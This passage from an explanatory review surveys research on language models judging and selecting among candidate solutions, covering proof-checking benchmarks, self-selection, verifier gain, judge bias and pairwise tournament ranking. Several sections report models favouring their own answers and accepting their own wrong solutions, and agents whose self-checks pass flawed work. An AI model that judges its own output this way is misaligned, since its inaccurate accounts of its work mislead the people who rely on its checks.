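*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder material, 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps. The table gives balanced accuracies. For the middle column, the model being tested had to find only the first wrong step. For the last column, it marked every step, and the first one it marked wrong counted as its answer.

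| Model | Judging the whole solution | Locating, asked directly | Locating, marking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% | 66.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9% | 46.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

The judging scores can be compared directly with the last column because they also come from marking every step. The two tasks are the same on solutions without errors, so the whole difference in scores comes from the flawed solutions. GPT-5 rejected the solution but named the wrong step in about a quarter of the flawed solutions, and the other three models did so in more than a third. Some of these answers may be nearly right, since naming a later consequence of the first error counts as a failure.

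Weaker models marked almost every step correct, so they rarely found an error. Increasing gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score for marking steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments barely helped gpt-oss-20B. These results suggest that a selector would do better to check a solution once with more reasoning than to check it many times quickly.

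### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, checks a judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems. Another model then compared each judge's verdict and reasoning with the experts' notes, and that model's scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

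| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked a sound reason. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, it nearly always had a good reason. If the models were used as selectors that judge each proof separately, GPT-5.5 would have a selection accuracy of about 76% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 67%. Typical proofs should be easier to judge, because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a much smaller test,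 in which an ordinary reading of the whole proof caught the errors in 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs.

The same pattern holds for programs, with a sharp improvement between model versions. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) planted small defects in 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow, so that the programs still ran but gave impossible results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program from its code, and could then run it and revise their verdicts.

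When Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking at length, correctly rejected a program, its explanation identified none of the planted defects 31% of the time. It often detected the effect of a reversed sign in the output but attributed it to another part of the code. The faulty program in the boots problem also has a reversed sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one actual defect every time, and only 3–5% of its explanations contained a false statement about the code. These results suggest that explanations from the newest models are more trustworthy than ChatGPT's were in 2023, although another model graded the explanations and the defects were artificial.

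Berman and colleagues also replaced the comments in some programs with comments from a different kind of simulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking then accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running the code. *CodeJudgeBench* found that comments usually help a judge, but a selector that gives them more weight than the code can reject a correct program.

### Wrong steps and gaps

A solution can fail because of a wrong step, which is a false statement or an invalid calculation, such as 194 × 490 = 94,860. It can also fail because of a gap, which is a missing case or a claim without enough support. For example, if the problem is to count the integers that satisfy *x*² = 9, a solution might give the answer 1 because 3² = 9. The calculation is correct, but the solution leaves out −3.

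Gaps in a proof appear to be harder to detect than errors. Pandit and colleagues examined mistakes by ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and found that it repeatedly accepted partial arguments. One proof claimed that an equality held in general but showed it only at a single point. Another split the problem into cases and left one out. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a graph theory proof that omitted the necessary assumption that the graph is connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 out of 1, while GPT-5.2 Pro noticed the omission. Without counts of the errors and gaps that the judges missed, these cases don't show how large the difference is.

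Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, offer an explanation. They examined flawed proofs that models had accepted and found that the judge had often supplied the missing argument itself and then approved the repaired proof. When a step was wrong, the judge tended to repeat the faulty reasoning and agree with it. In one prompt, they make use of the tendency to repair proofs: they instruct the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

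Prompts that find more errors also reject more correct proofs. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent write 12 prompts for catching errors. Across the 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120B found nearly all of the 140 errors in a test set, but with the strictest prompt alone it found only 108. Some of the prompts also made the model reject as many as 37% of correct proofs.

Researchers disagree about what a judge should do with a gap in a solution. A prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, forbids the judge to fill gaps and has it record them separately from errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead uses a prompt that tells the judge to try to fill a gap first and not to report routine omissions. The second approach makes more sense for choosing between final answers, since an answer can be right even if its solution skips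 a justification. The prompt should still tell the judge to check for missing cases, because these can change the answer.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In one of Tyen and colleagues' examples, PaLM 2 dropped *hypochlorite* from its list while sorting four words, but the word reappeared in the final line and the answer was correct. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls such solutions *false positives* because they pass a test that checks only the answer.

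Right-answer solutions that contain errors are a problem for a selector that works by finding errors, because both candidates on a discordant question may then contain one. Suppose a selector could tell perfectly whether a solution contains any error, and picked at random when both did. Its selection accuracy would be 1 − *p*/2, where *p* is the share of right-answer solutions that contain an error. The next table applies this formula to the shares that Zheng and colleagues report.

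| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Selection accuracy of a perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 98% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 74% |

Checking for any error works almost as well as knowing the answer on grade-school problems. But on olympiad problems, a selector that detected every error would still choose wrongly a quarter of the time, so it must also work out whether an error affects the answer. Kong and colleagues' experts similarly distinguished *fatal* errors, which invalidate the argument, from *recoverable* ones, such as slips in notation. They marked the whole proof rather than stopping at the first error, because that error is often trivial.

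The solutions in the table came from Qwen and Llama models of 2024 or earlier, and stronger models produce fewer false positives. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested newer models on 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only by faulty reasoning. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 right answers through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini reached 12 of its 25 that way. The researchers picked these questions because they invite false positives, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower.

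### Solving the problem again

A selector can avoid checking steps altogether. It solves the problem itself and picks the candidate with the same answer. Let *s* be the share of discordant questions on which its new answer matches the right candidate, and *m* the share on which it matches the wrong one. If it picks at random when neither matches, its selection accuracy is

*S* = *s* + ½(1 − *s* − *m*) = ½ + ½(*s* − *m*).

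A selector that gets the right answer 60% of the time and repeats the wrong candidate's answer 30% of the time would have a selection accuracy of 65%. If it repeated the wrong answer as often as it found the right one, it would do no better than a coin toss.

When the same model writes the solutions and chooses between them, it may just repeat an earlier answer. If the selector solved the problem in words, using the same prompt and greedy decoding that produced the original solution in words, it would write that solution again and always pick it. This could explain ChatGPT's strong bias toward solutions in words, but so could a general bias toward prose. Solving the problem again adds information only if something changes, such as the model, the method or the amount of reasoning.

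A model can also have the right answer without finding the mistake. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct solution. This may not matter for selection, since a correct answer is enough to pick the matching candidate. It matters for proofs, because both candidates reach the same conclusion and the model can't choose between them by matching an answer.

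### One problem, different choices

The concert problem shows how these approaches can lead to different picks. In the original pair, the solution in words gives 38 and the program gives 40. We can replace the program with an invented solution: "20% of 48 is 8, and 48 − 8 = 40." It takes the percentage of the wrong number, as the solution in words does, and then miscalculates it, but the two mistakes cancel and the answer is right.

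| How the selector chooses | 38 or the program's 40 | 38 or the lucky 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the solution with fewer wrong steps | 40, right | 38, wrong |
| Solves the problem again, correctly | 40, right | 40, right |
| Solves it again, but takes 20% of 48 | 38, wrong | 38, wrong |
| Rejects the solution that rounds its answer | 40, right | 40, right |

Counting errors fails on the second pair because the lucky solution has two mistakes and the other has one. A selector could instead check each answer by adding 20%, which gives 48 for 40 and 45.6 for 38. This check requires neither a full new solution nor a list of errors, but it works only when the selector can put an answer back into the question.

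The selector chooses correctly both times by rejecting the rounded answer, but the rounding is unrelated to the mistake. If Courtney had reported 60 people, the wrong solution would have given 60 − 12 = 48, which needs no rounding, so rejecting rounded answers would not have favored the correct answer of 50.

A developer can test how much a selector relies on the candidates' reasoning by running it again with only the question and the two final answers. If selection accuracy stays the same, the selector is probably solving the problem again or picking the answer that looks more plausible, and including the reasoning only adds computation.

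## Whether models judge their own solutions better than they solve

Self-selection depends on checking being easier than solving. Experiments since 2024 suggest that checking is usually only slightly easier when a model has to find its own mistakes. This could have several causes, each of which would need a different fix.

### Picking from one's own samples

The main negative result comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. Each of 14 models generated four answers to a question at temperature 0.7, then read all four and chose one. The researchers scored the chosen answer and also a random one of the four, which on average gives the accuracy of a single sample. Because both scores come from the same set of answers, the difference between them measures what the model's own judgement adds.

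The tasks were GSM8K, general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and instruction following (MT-Bench). The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K, random pick | GSM8K, model's pick | TriviaQA, random pick | TriviaQA, model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
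| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.6 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 80.1 |

The model's pick was significantly better than a random one in only two of 55 combinations of model and task. These were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA. (The paper counts 56 combinations, but the researchers left GPT-4-turbo out of MT-Bench to avoid self-evaluation, because GPT-4 grades it.) Stronger models tended to do better, and the pick beat a random one in all seven results for the two OpenAI models, but the gains were small.

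The count of 54 probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the true difference is zero, and some of the printed p-values look too high. On TriviaQA, for example, LLaMA-3 70B went from 64.2% to 65.3%, a gain of about 197 questions out of 17,944. A one-sided McNemar test on those scores would give a p-value of at most about 0.04, however often the two picks differed in correctness, but the paper prints 0.09. Unless the runs used fewer questions than the paper lists, a few more of the small gains are probably real.

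Some of the losses come from formatting, because a model that failed to name one of the four answers received the score of its worst candidate. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA, but 25.8% of its choices were invalid. A working system can avoid this penalty by picking at random when a choice is invalid, as Zhao and colleagues' system did.

### More exemplars and easier mistakes

Jiang and colleagues then tried to improve the choosing prompt for the three LLaMA-2 Chat models, which had done badly. The GSM8K prompt originally had two exemplars. The table shows the accuracy of the model's pick minus that of a random pick, in percentage points, as they added more exemplars.

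| Model | 2 exemplars | 4 exemplars | 6 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | −2.8 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | −5.5 | −5.9 | −6.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | −5.9 | −5.8 | −3.9 |

More exemplars helped the smallest and largest models but made the middle-sized one worse, and none of the three did meaningfully better than random choice. On TriviaQA, extra exemplars changed the difference by at most 1.1 points.

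Adding reasoning to the exemplars made little difference on TriviaQA and MT-Bench. The GSM8K exemplars already included reasoning. One goes through four solutions to a problem about gymnasts and points out mistakes such as 16 × 3 = 64 before naming the best. The poor GSM8K results therefore can't be due to prompts that made the models choose without reasoning first, although none of these models had the training in long reasoning that later models have. Rewording the instructions didn't help the 13B model, and having the 7B and 70B models score each answer separately gave similar results on GSM8K.

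The models chose better when the wrong answers were easier to rule out. For TriviaQA, the researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct answer to some other question, so a question about a person might have a city among its options. For GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. Every model they tested on GSM8K improved, and on TriviaQA the model's pick beat the random pick by a wide margin. So the models could follow the instructions and reject an implausible answer, but they had trouble with the mistakes they were likely to make themselves.

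Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gained between 4 and 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Their early training involved filling in missing stretches of text, while the other models learned to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference, but warn that the training data differed too. On GSM8K, the Flan models gained about a point or less.

### How this fits with the 2023 gains

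The difference that Jiang and colleagues measured depends on how well the model chooses and on how many questions are mixed, meaning that their four answers include both right and wrong ones. Each mixed question contributes the model's chance of picking a right answer minus the share of the four answers that are right.

Suppose that on every mixed question two answers are right and two are wrong, and that the selector picks a right one 80% of the time. If 30% of all questions are mixed, it gains 9 points over random choice. If only 5% are mixed, it gains 1.5 points. A randomly chosen GPT-4-turbo answer was right on 93.6% of GSM8K questions, so perfect selection could have added at most 6.4 points, and less if all four answers to some questions were wrong. The paper doesn't report how often all four were wrong, so readers can't calculate the selection accuracy behind GPT-4-turbo's 0.7-point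 gain.

Zhao and colleagues' results look more similar on the same scale. On GSM8K, their selector beat random choice, which would score the average of its two methods, by about 6.8 points for Codex, 2.6 for ChatGPT and 1.3 for GPT-4. In Jiang and colleagues' test, later versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) gained 1.1 and 0.7 points. Codex gained much more because its two methods were discordant on 27% of the questions.

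The choice is probably also easier when the two solutions come from different methods. ChatGPT's selection accuracy on GSM8K was 60.4% when it chose between a solution in words and a program, but 52.2% when it chose between two solutions in words. Two solutions from the same method can look almost identical apart from the mistake, while a program and a solution in words set the problem out differently, which may reveal an error that would be hard to see in either format alone.

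### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues measured a different use of a model's judgement. In their setting, a solver keeps writing solutions until a checker accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of correct answers should approach the checker's *precision*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. They define

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

If the solver's accuracy is *g*, and the checker accepts a share *t* of right solutions and rejects a share *u* of wrong ones, then

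precision = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *u*)).

The next table shows this calculation for three invented cases. The last column is the selection accuracy, (*t* + *u*)/2, that the same checker would have if it judged two candidates separately.

| Solver accuracy | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verifier gain | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 17 points | 75% |
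| 60% | 90% | 80% | 3 points | 55% |
| 95% | 90% | 40% | 3 points | 75% |

A gain of 3 points can therefore mean that the checker is barely better than a coin toss, or that it is good but has few of the solver's mistakes to correct. The gain is positive only when selection accuracy is above one half.

The formula assumes that the solver would get every problem right on some attempt. If the solver never solves a problem, more attempts can't help, however good the checker is. Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 solver–checker pairs. The predicted gains matched the actual ones better when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

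By this measure, the reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training, which raised Qwen3's solving accuracy by 35.4%, similarly made the models better at checking other families' solutions but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

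Part of that contrast arises because a strong model's own solutions contain few errors to remove. The other families include models with as few as half a billion parameters, whose errors are frequent and probably easier to detect. The share of wrong solutions that a checker accepts depends on how obvious the errors are, not on how many there are, so a fair test of self-checking has to give every checker the same wrong solutions.

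### Checks already made while solving

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their work while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me verify", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Those two older families gained more from checking themselves.

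Suppose a model would make 20 mistakes in 100 solutions but catches 10 of them by checking its work as it solves. The only mistakes left for a later check by the same model are the 10 it has already missed once. If the model hadn't checked while solving, all 20 would be left, including the 10 it can catch.

However, a search for phrases can't show that a check took place. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer. The four model families also differ in training data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking.

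Agents that work through a computer's command line provide more direct evidence, because their checks are actions that researchers can count. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten of them. After reaching a complete solution, the agents tried to check it 99.53% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

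*CLI-Universe* (2026) also traced many failures of strong agents to weak, wrong or missing checks. A GPT-5.4 judge attributed 47–60% of failures by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to this cause. GPT-5.3-Codex often skipped the check altogether in this study, so how often agents check may depend on the software that runs them, but agents missed errors in both studies.

### Repeating the same mistake

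Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran a fairer comparison than Lu and colleagues did. Six open models that read images answered medical questions about scans and slides. Each model then judged the same wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model wrote each one. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the models were as judges and in how easy their errors were to accept.

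All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

To find out why, the researchers had the models answer the question again without seeing the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases with a wrong answer, the new answer was the same as the old one or compatible with it, because the model misread the image in the same way both times. Neither a preference for familiar text nor deference to a proposed answer can explain this agreement, since the model could not see its earlier answer.

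The models were small and the task was hard. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. In a separate comparison, false acceptance was 22–34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones. A large model that can redo a sum has ways to correct its first mistake that these models lacked, but it could still misread a problem's wording the same way twice.

Jin and colleagues had more success when they turned the disagreement between two answers into a narrow question. One call to the model identified what the image would have to show for one answer to be right and the other wrong. A fresh call looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule then decided whether to keep the original answer. This method overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, and 12.1% of the right ones.

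A selector for word problems could use the same idea, because its two candidates already disagree. For the boots problem, the narrow question would be "Which costs more, the boots or the two pairs of heels together?" The selector would answer it before reading either solution.

### Preference for one's own work

A model may also favour its own answers even when it could recognise that they are worse. This bias is hard to measure because an unbiased model will also often pick its own answers if they are the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer got from outside judges. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Some of that gap could come from the outside judges, since each may also rank its own answers too high and other models'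 answers too low.

Hiding the authors' names would have done little to reduce the bias here. Revealing them was expected to increase it, but instead reduced it by only about 8%. The models must have been responding mainly to something in the answers themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

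A model's preference for its own output can extend to the output of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges of text about images and found that, in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the other model's output. All the judges in the study also favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly.

This bias matters less for a selector like Zhao and colleagues', because one model has written both candidates and a general preference for its own work applies to both. The model could still favour the candidate closer to its usual style, which might be one reason ChatGPT so often picked solutions in words. The bias is a bigger risk when a selector chooses between its own solution and another model's. Comparing the selector's accuracy on damage and rescue questions would reveal such a preference.

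### Better solvers are not always better judges

Kong and colleagues tested recent models on both proving theorems and judging proofs. The last column below again gives the selection accuracy each model would have if it judged two proofs separately.

| Model | Score on undergraduate proofs | Score on doctoral-exam proofs | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 48.9 | 76% |
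| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost three times as high as gpt-oss-120b at writing undergraduate proofs but was no better at judging them. GLM-5.2 was worse than Opus 4.8 at writing proofs but better at judging them. The proofs came from several models, so these results don't measure how well a model judges its own work, but they show that developers can't choose a model to select solutions by how well it solves problems.

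The figures also don't show that these models judge better than they prove. Random judgments would be right 50% of the time, but a random proof is almost never right, so the 76% score for judging can't be compared directly with a score for proving. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both abilities on the same candidates. None of the newer studies does that with current models.

### Recognising facts

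Factual questions are one area where models clearly recognise more correct answers than they can produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to state the fact before they lost the ability to confirm it.

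GPT-5.4 shows the same gap on the scores of old basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked about a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Given two different scores, one of them right, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. With ties broken at random, its selection accuracy would be 84%.

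This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that checking helps least on factual questions. The results probably differ because the candidate answers come from different sources. In the basketball test, the researchers supplied the correct score and made up the wrong ones. A model that selects from its own answers can recognise the correct score only if it has produced it at least once, which it often can't do. It may also find its own wrong answers harder to reject than made-up ones.

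A test on the weekly Billboard song chart supports this. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song held a certain position in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained models on invented facts. After a fact changed, the models stated the new version but still confirmed the old one as well. A selector could therefore judge two conflicting answers to be correct. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing and confirming facts.

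### What a different model adds

If a model repeats its own mistakes, the obvious solution is to have another model choose. How much this helps depends on how different the second model's mistakes are, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether agents' work met written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on average on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude tended to be too lenient.

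Low overlap doesn't mean that the errors are independent, though. Overlap here is the percentage of items that both judges get wrong, out of all the items that at least one gets wrong. Two independent judges who are each wrong on 15% of items would overlap by only 8%. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 models were each over 90% accurate on stock prices, but their remaining failures coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict.

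*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found stronger dependence. Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Because they shared errors, the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *ρ*, *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so nine judges are equivalent to two when *ρ* is about 0.44.

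According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

These results favour using one good selector from another model family over a panel, provided that it chooses more accurately than the original model on the builder's own discordant questions. A much weaker model may make different mistakes from the original and still choose worse.

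### Training a model to check itself

Chen and colleagues tested whether training could improve self-checking. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, rewarding one version for solving problems correctly and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. Equal numbers of those solutions were right and wrong, so that the model couldn't succeed by always accepting. The table shows how accurately the models then judged solutions by a different model.

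| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve did not improve the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving doesn't bring better checking, but their largest model's judgement improved almost as much from training to solve as from training to check. The advantage of training to check may therefore shrink as models get larger. They didn't test any larger models.

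The 7B model also solved problems almost as well after learning only to check solutions as it did after learning only to solve. It averaged 38.4% over six mathematics benchmarks after training to check and 38.9% after training to solve, and training to check made its solutions about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average to 40.3%.

The researchers then added the 1.5B model's checks to a majority vote over its own solutions, which is closer to what a selector does. When the model had not been trained to check, this brought no real benefit and lowered the score on the Minerva benchmark by 3.6 points. With that training, the checks added 1.2 points on MATH500, 1.4 on OlympiadBench and nothing on Minerva. They also raised the AIME 2025 score from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 problems.

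Larger developers have also trained models to check solutions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes advanced reasoning models that wrote good solutions but often couldn't judge them reliably, and the developers added self-checking to LongCat's training. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert judgements of proofs and 1,200 repaired proofs. They ran this checker eight times on each proof and failed the proof if any run rejected it. The checker clearly beat GPT-5.5 on a separate test set, but it's uncertain how much of its advantage came from the training and how much from the eight runs.

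Training a model on solutions it selects itself is likely to bring diminishing returns. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model this process and find that the model's advantage at checking over solving shrinks exponentially towards a limit.

### Which explanation fits best

Shared blind spots are the best-supported explanation. They explain why Jin and colleagues' models gave the same wrong answer again without seeing their first one, and why Jiang and colleagues' models did better when the wrong answers were not their own. The idea that reasoning models have already checked their work fits well with this, because the errors that survive a model's first check are the ones in its blind spots. Self-preference is real, but most of the evidence for it comes from judging the quality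 of open-ended answers, and it gives a model little reason to favor one candidate over the other when it wrote both.

To find out which problem a selector has, a builder can take the discordant questions it got wrong and have the same model solve each one from scratch, without either candidate in the prompt. If the model mostly reaches the wrong answers it chose before, better instructions are unlikely to help, and the selector needs a different model, a tool or a narrower question. If it mostly gets the right answers, something in the candidates is misleading it, and the builder can first try changing their order, their format or the amount of reasoning in the prompt.

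## Comparing side by side, and choosing among many candidates

A selector can judge candidates separately or together. In *pointwise* judging, the model scores each candidate in its own call and the system picks the highest score. In *pairwise* judging, the model reads two candidates in one prompt and says which is better, as Zhao and colleagues' selector did. With only two candidates, pairwise judging takes one call instead of two.

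Reading two solutions together shows where they differ. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives the example of counting the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution keeps the 7 in a fixed position and gives 8 arrangements. The other allows the 7 to be in any of the seven positions and gives 56, which is correct. Either solution could seem correct on its own, but side by side they differ by a factor of 7, so the judge only has to work out whether rotations count as different. The judge picked 56 with four of the five judging prompts and had no preference with the fifth, which asked it to check units.

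### Why separate scores tie

Pointwise scores often *saturate*, meaning the model gives so many candidates the top mark that the scores no longer separate them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem with 16 candidate programs, 4 of them correct. The model gave 12 of them a score of 10 out of 10, and the system picked one that was too slow to pass. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviewed ten other models and gave every one of them 9 or 9.5, although their answers clearly differed in quality.

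*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two or more responses to a prompt tied for the top score, so that the system had to pick among them at random. The table shows the results for three judges, which scored the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats.

| Format | Prompts with a tie for first place |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% |
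| Score from 1 to 5 | 60–66% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 40–47% |
| Every pair compared | 4–10% |

The judges mostly used multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, so it separated responses only about as well as a scale with 7 to 12 equally used values would.

The three judges had similar numbers of ties in each format, but other judges differ more. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that Qwen3 judges gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. Scores can also change from run to run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same response. When most candidates score within a point of each other, a change of a point or less can decide which one is chosen.

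### The V1 ranking procedure

Comparing every pair of candidates avoids most ties, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. Singh and colleagues' procedure compares only some of them:

1. Every candidate starts with a quality score of 0.5.
2. The system pairs the candidates at random. It then finds more opponents for each one until it has faced at least two, choosing opponents whose current scores are close to its own.
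3. In each comparison, the model reasons about both solutions and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie.
4. The system weights the result by the difference between the ratings and updates both quality scores.
5. Once every candidate has faced two opponents, the system ranks them all and pairs close rivals, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does. It repeats this until it has used up its budget of comparisons.
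6. It returns the candidate with the highest quality score.

If candidates *i* and *j* receive ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the weight of their comparison is

*w*ᵢⱼ = max(|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / 9, 0.1).

A win by 10 to 1 has a weight of 1, and a tie has the minimum weight of 0.1. The quality score of candidate *i* is its weighted win rate,

*μ*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

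Comparing closely ranked candidates is worthwhile because the result is hard to predict. Comparing the best candidate with the worst would probably only confirm their existing ranking.

### An example with four candidates

The ratings below are invented. Candidate C is the correct one.

| Round | Comparison | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | 7–7 | 0.10 |
| 1 | B and D | 8–5 | 0.33 |
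| 2 | A and B | 6–7 | 0.11 |
| 2 | C and D | 9–3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | B and C | 4–9 | 0.56 |
| 3 | A and D | 6–4 | 0.22 |

After two rounds, every candidate has faced two opponents. B has won both its comparisons, so its quality score is 1. C has a tie and a clear win, so its score is (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.67) / (0.10 + 0.67) = 0.93. A scores 0.24 and D scores 0. If the system stopped here, it would return B, which is wrong.

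B and C have the closest scores and haven't been compared yet, so the third round compares them. C wins clearly and finishes with a score of 0.96. A finishes with 0.63, B with 0.44 and D with 0, so the system returns C.

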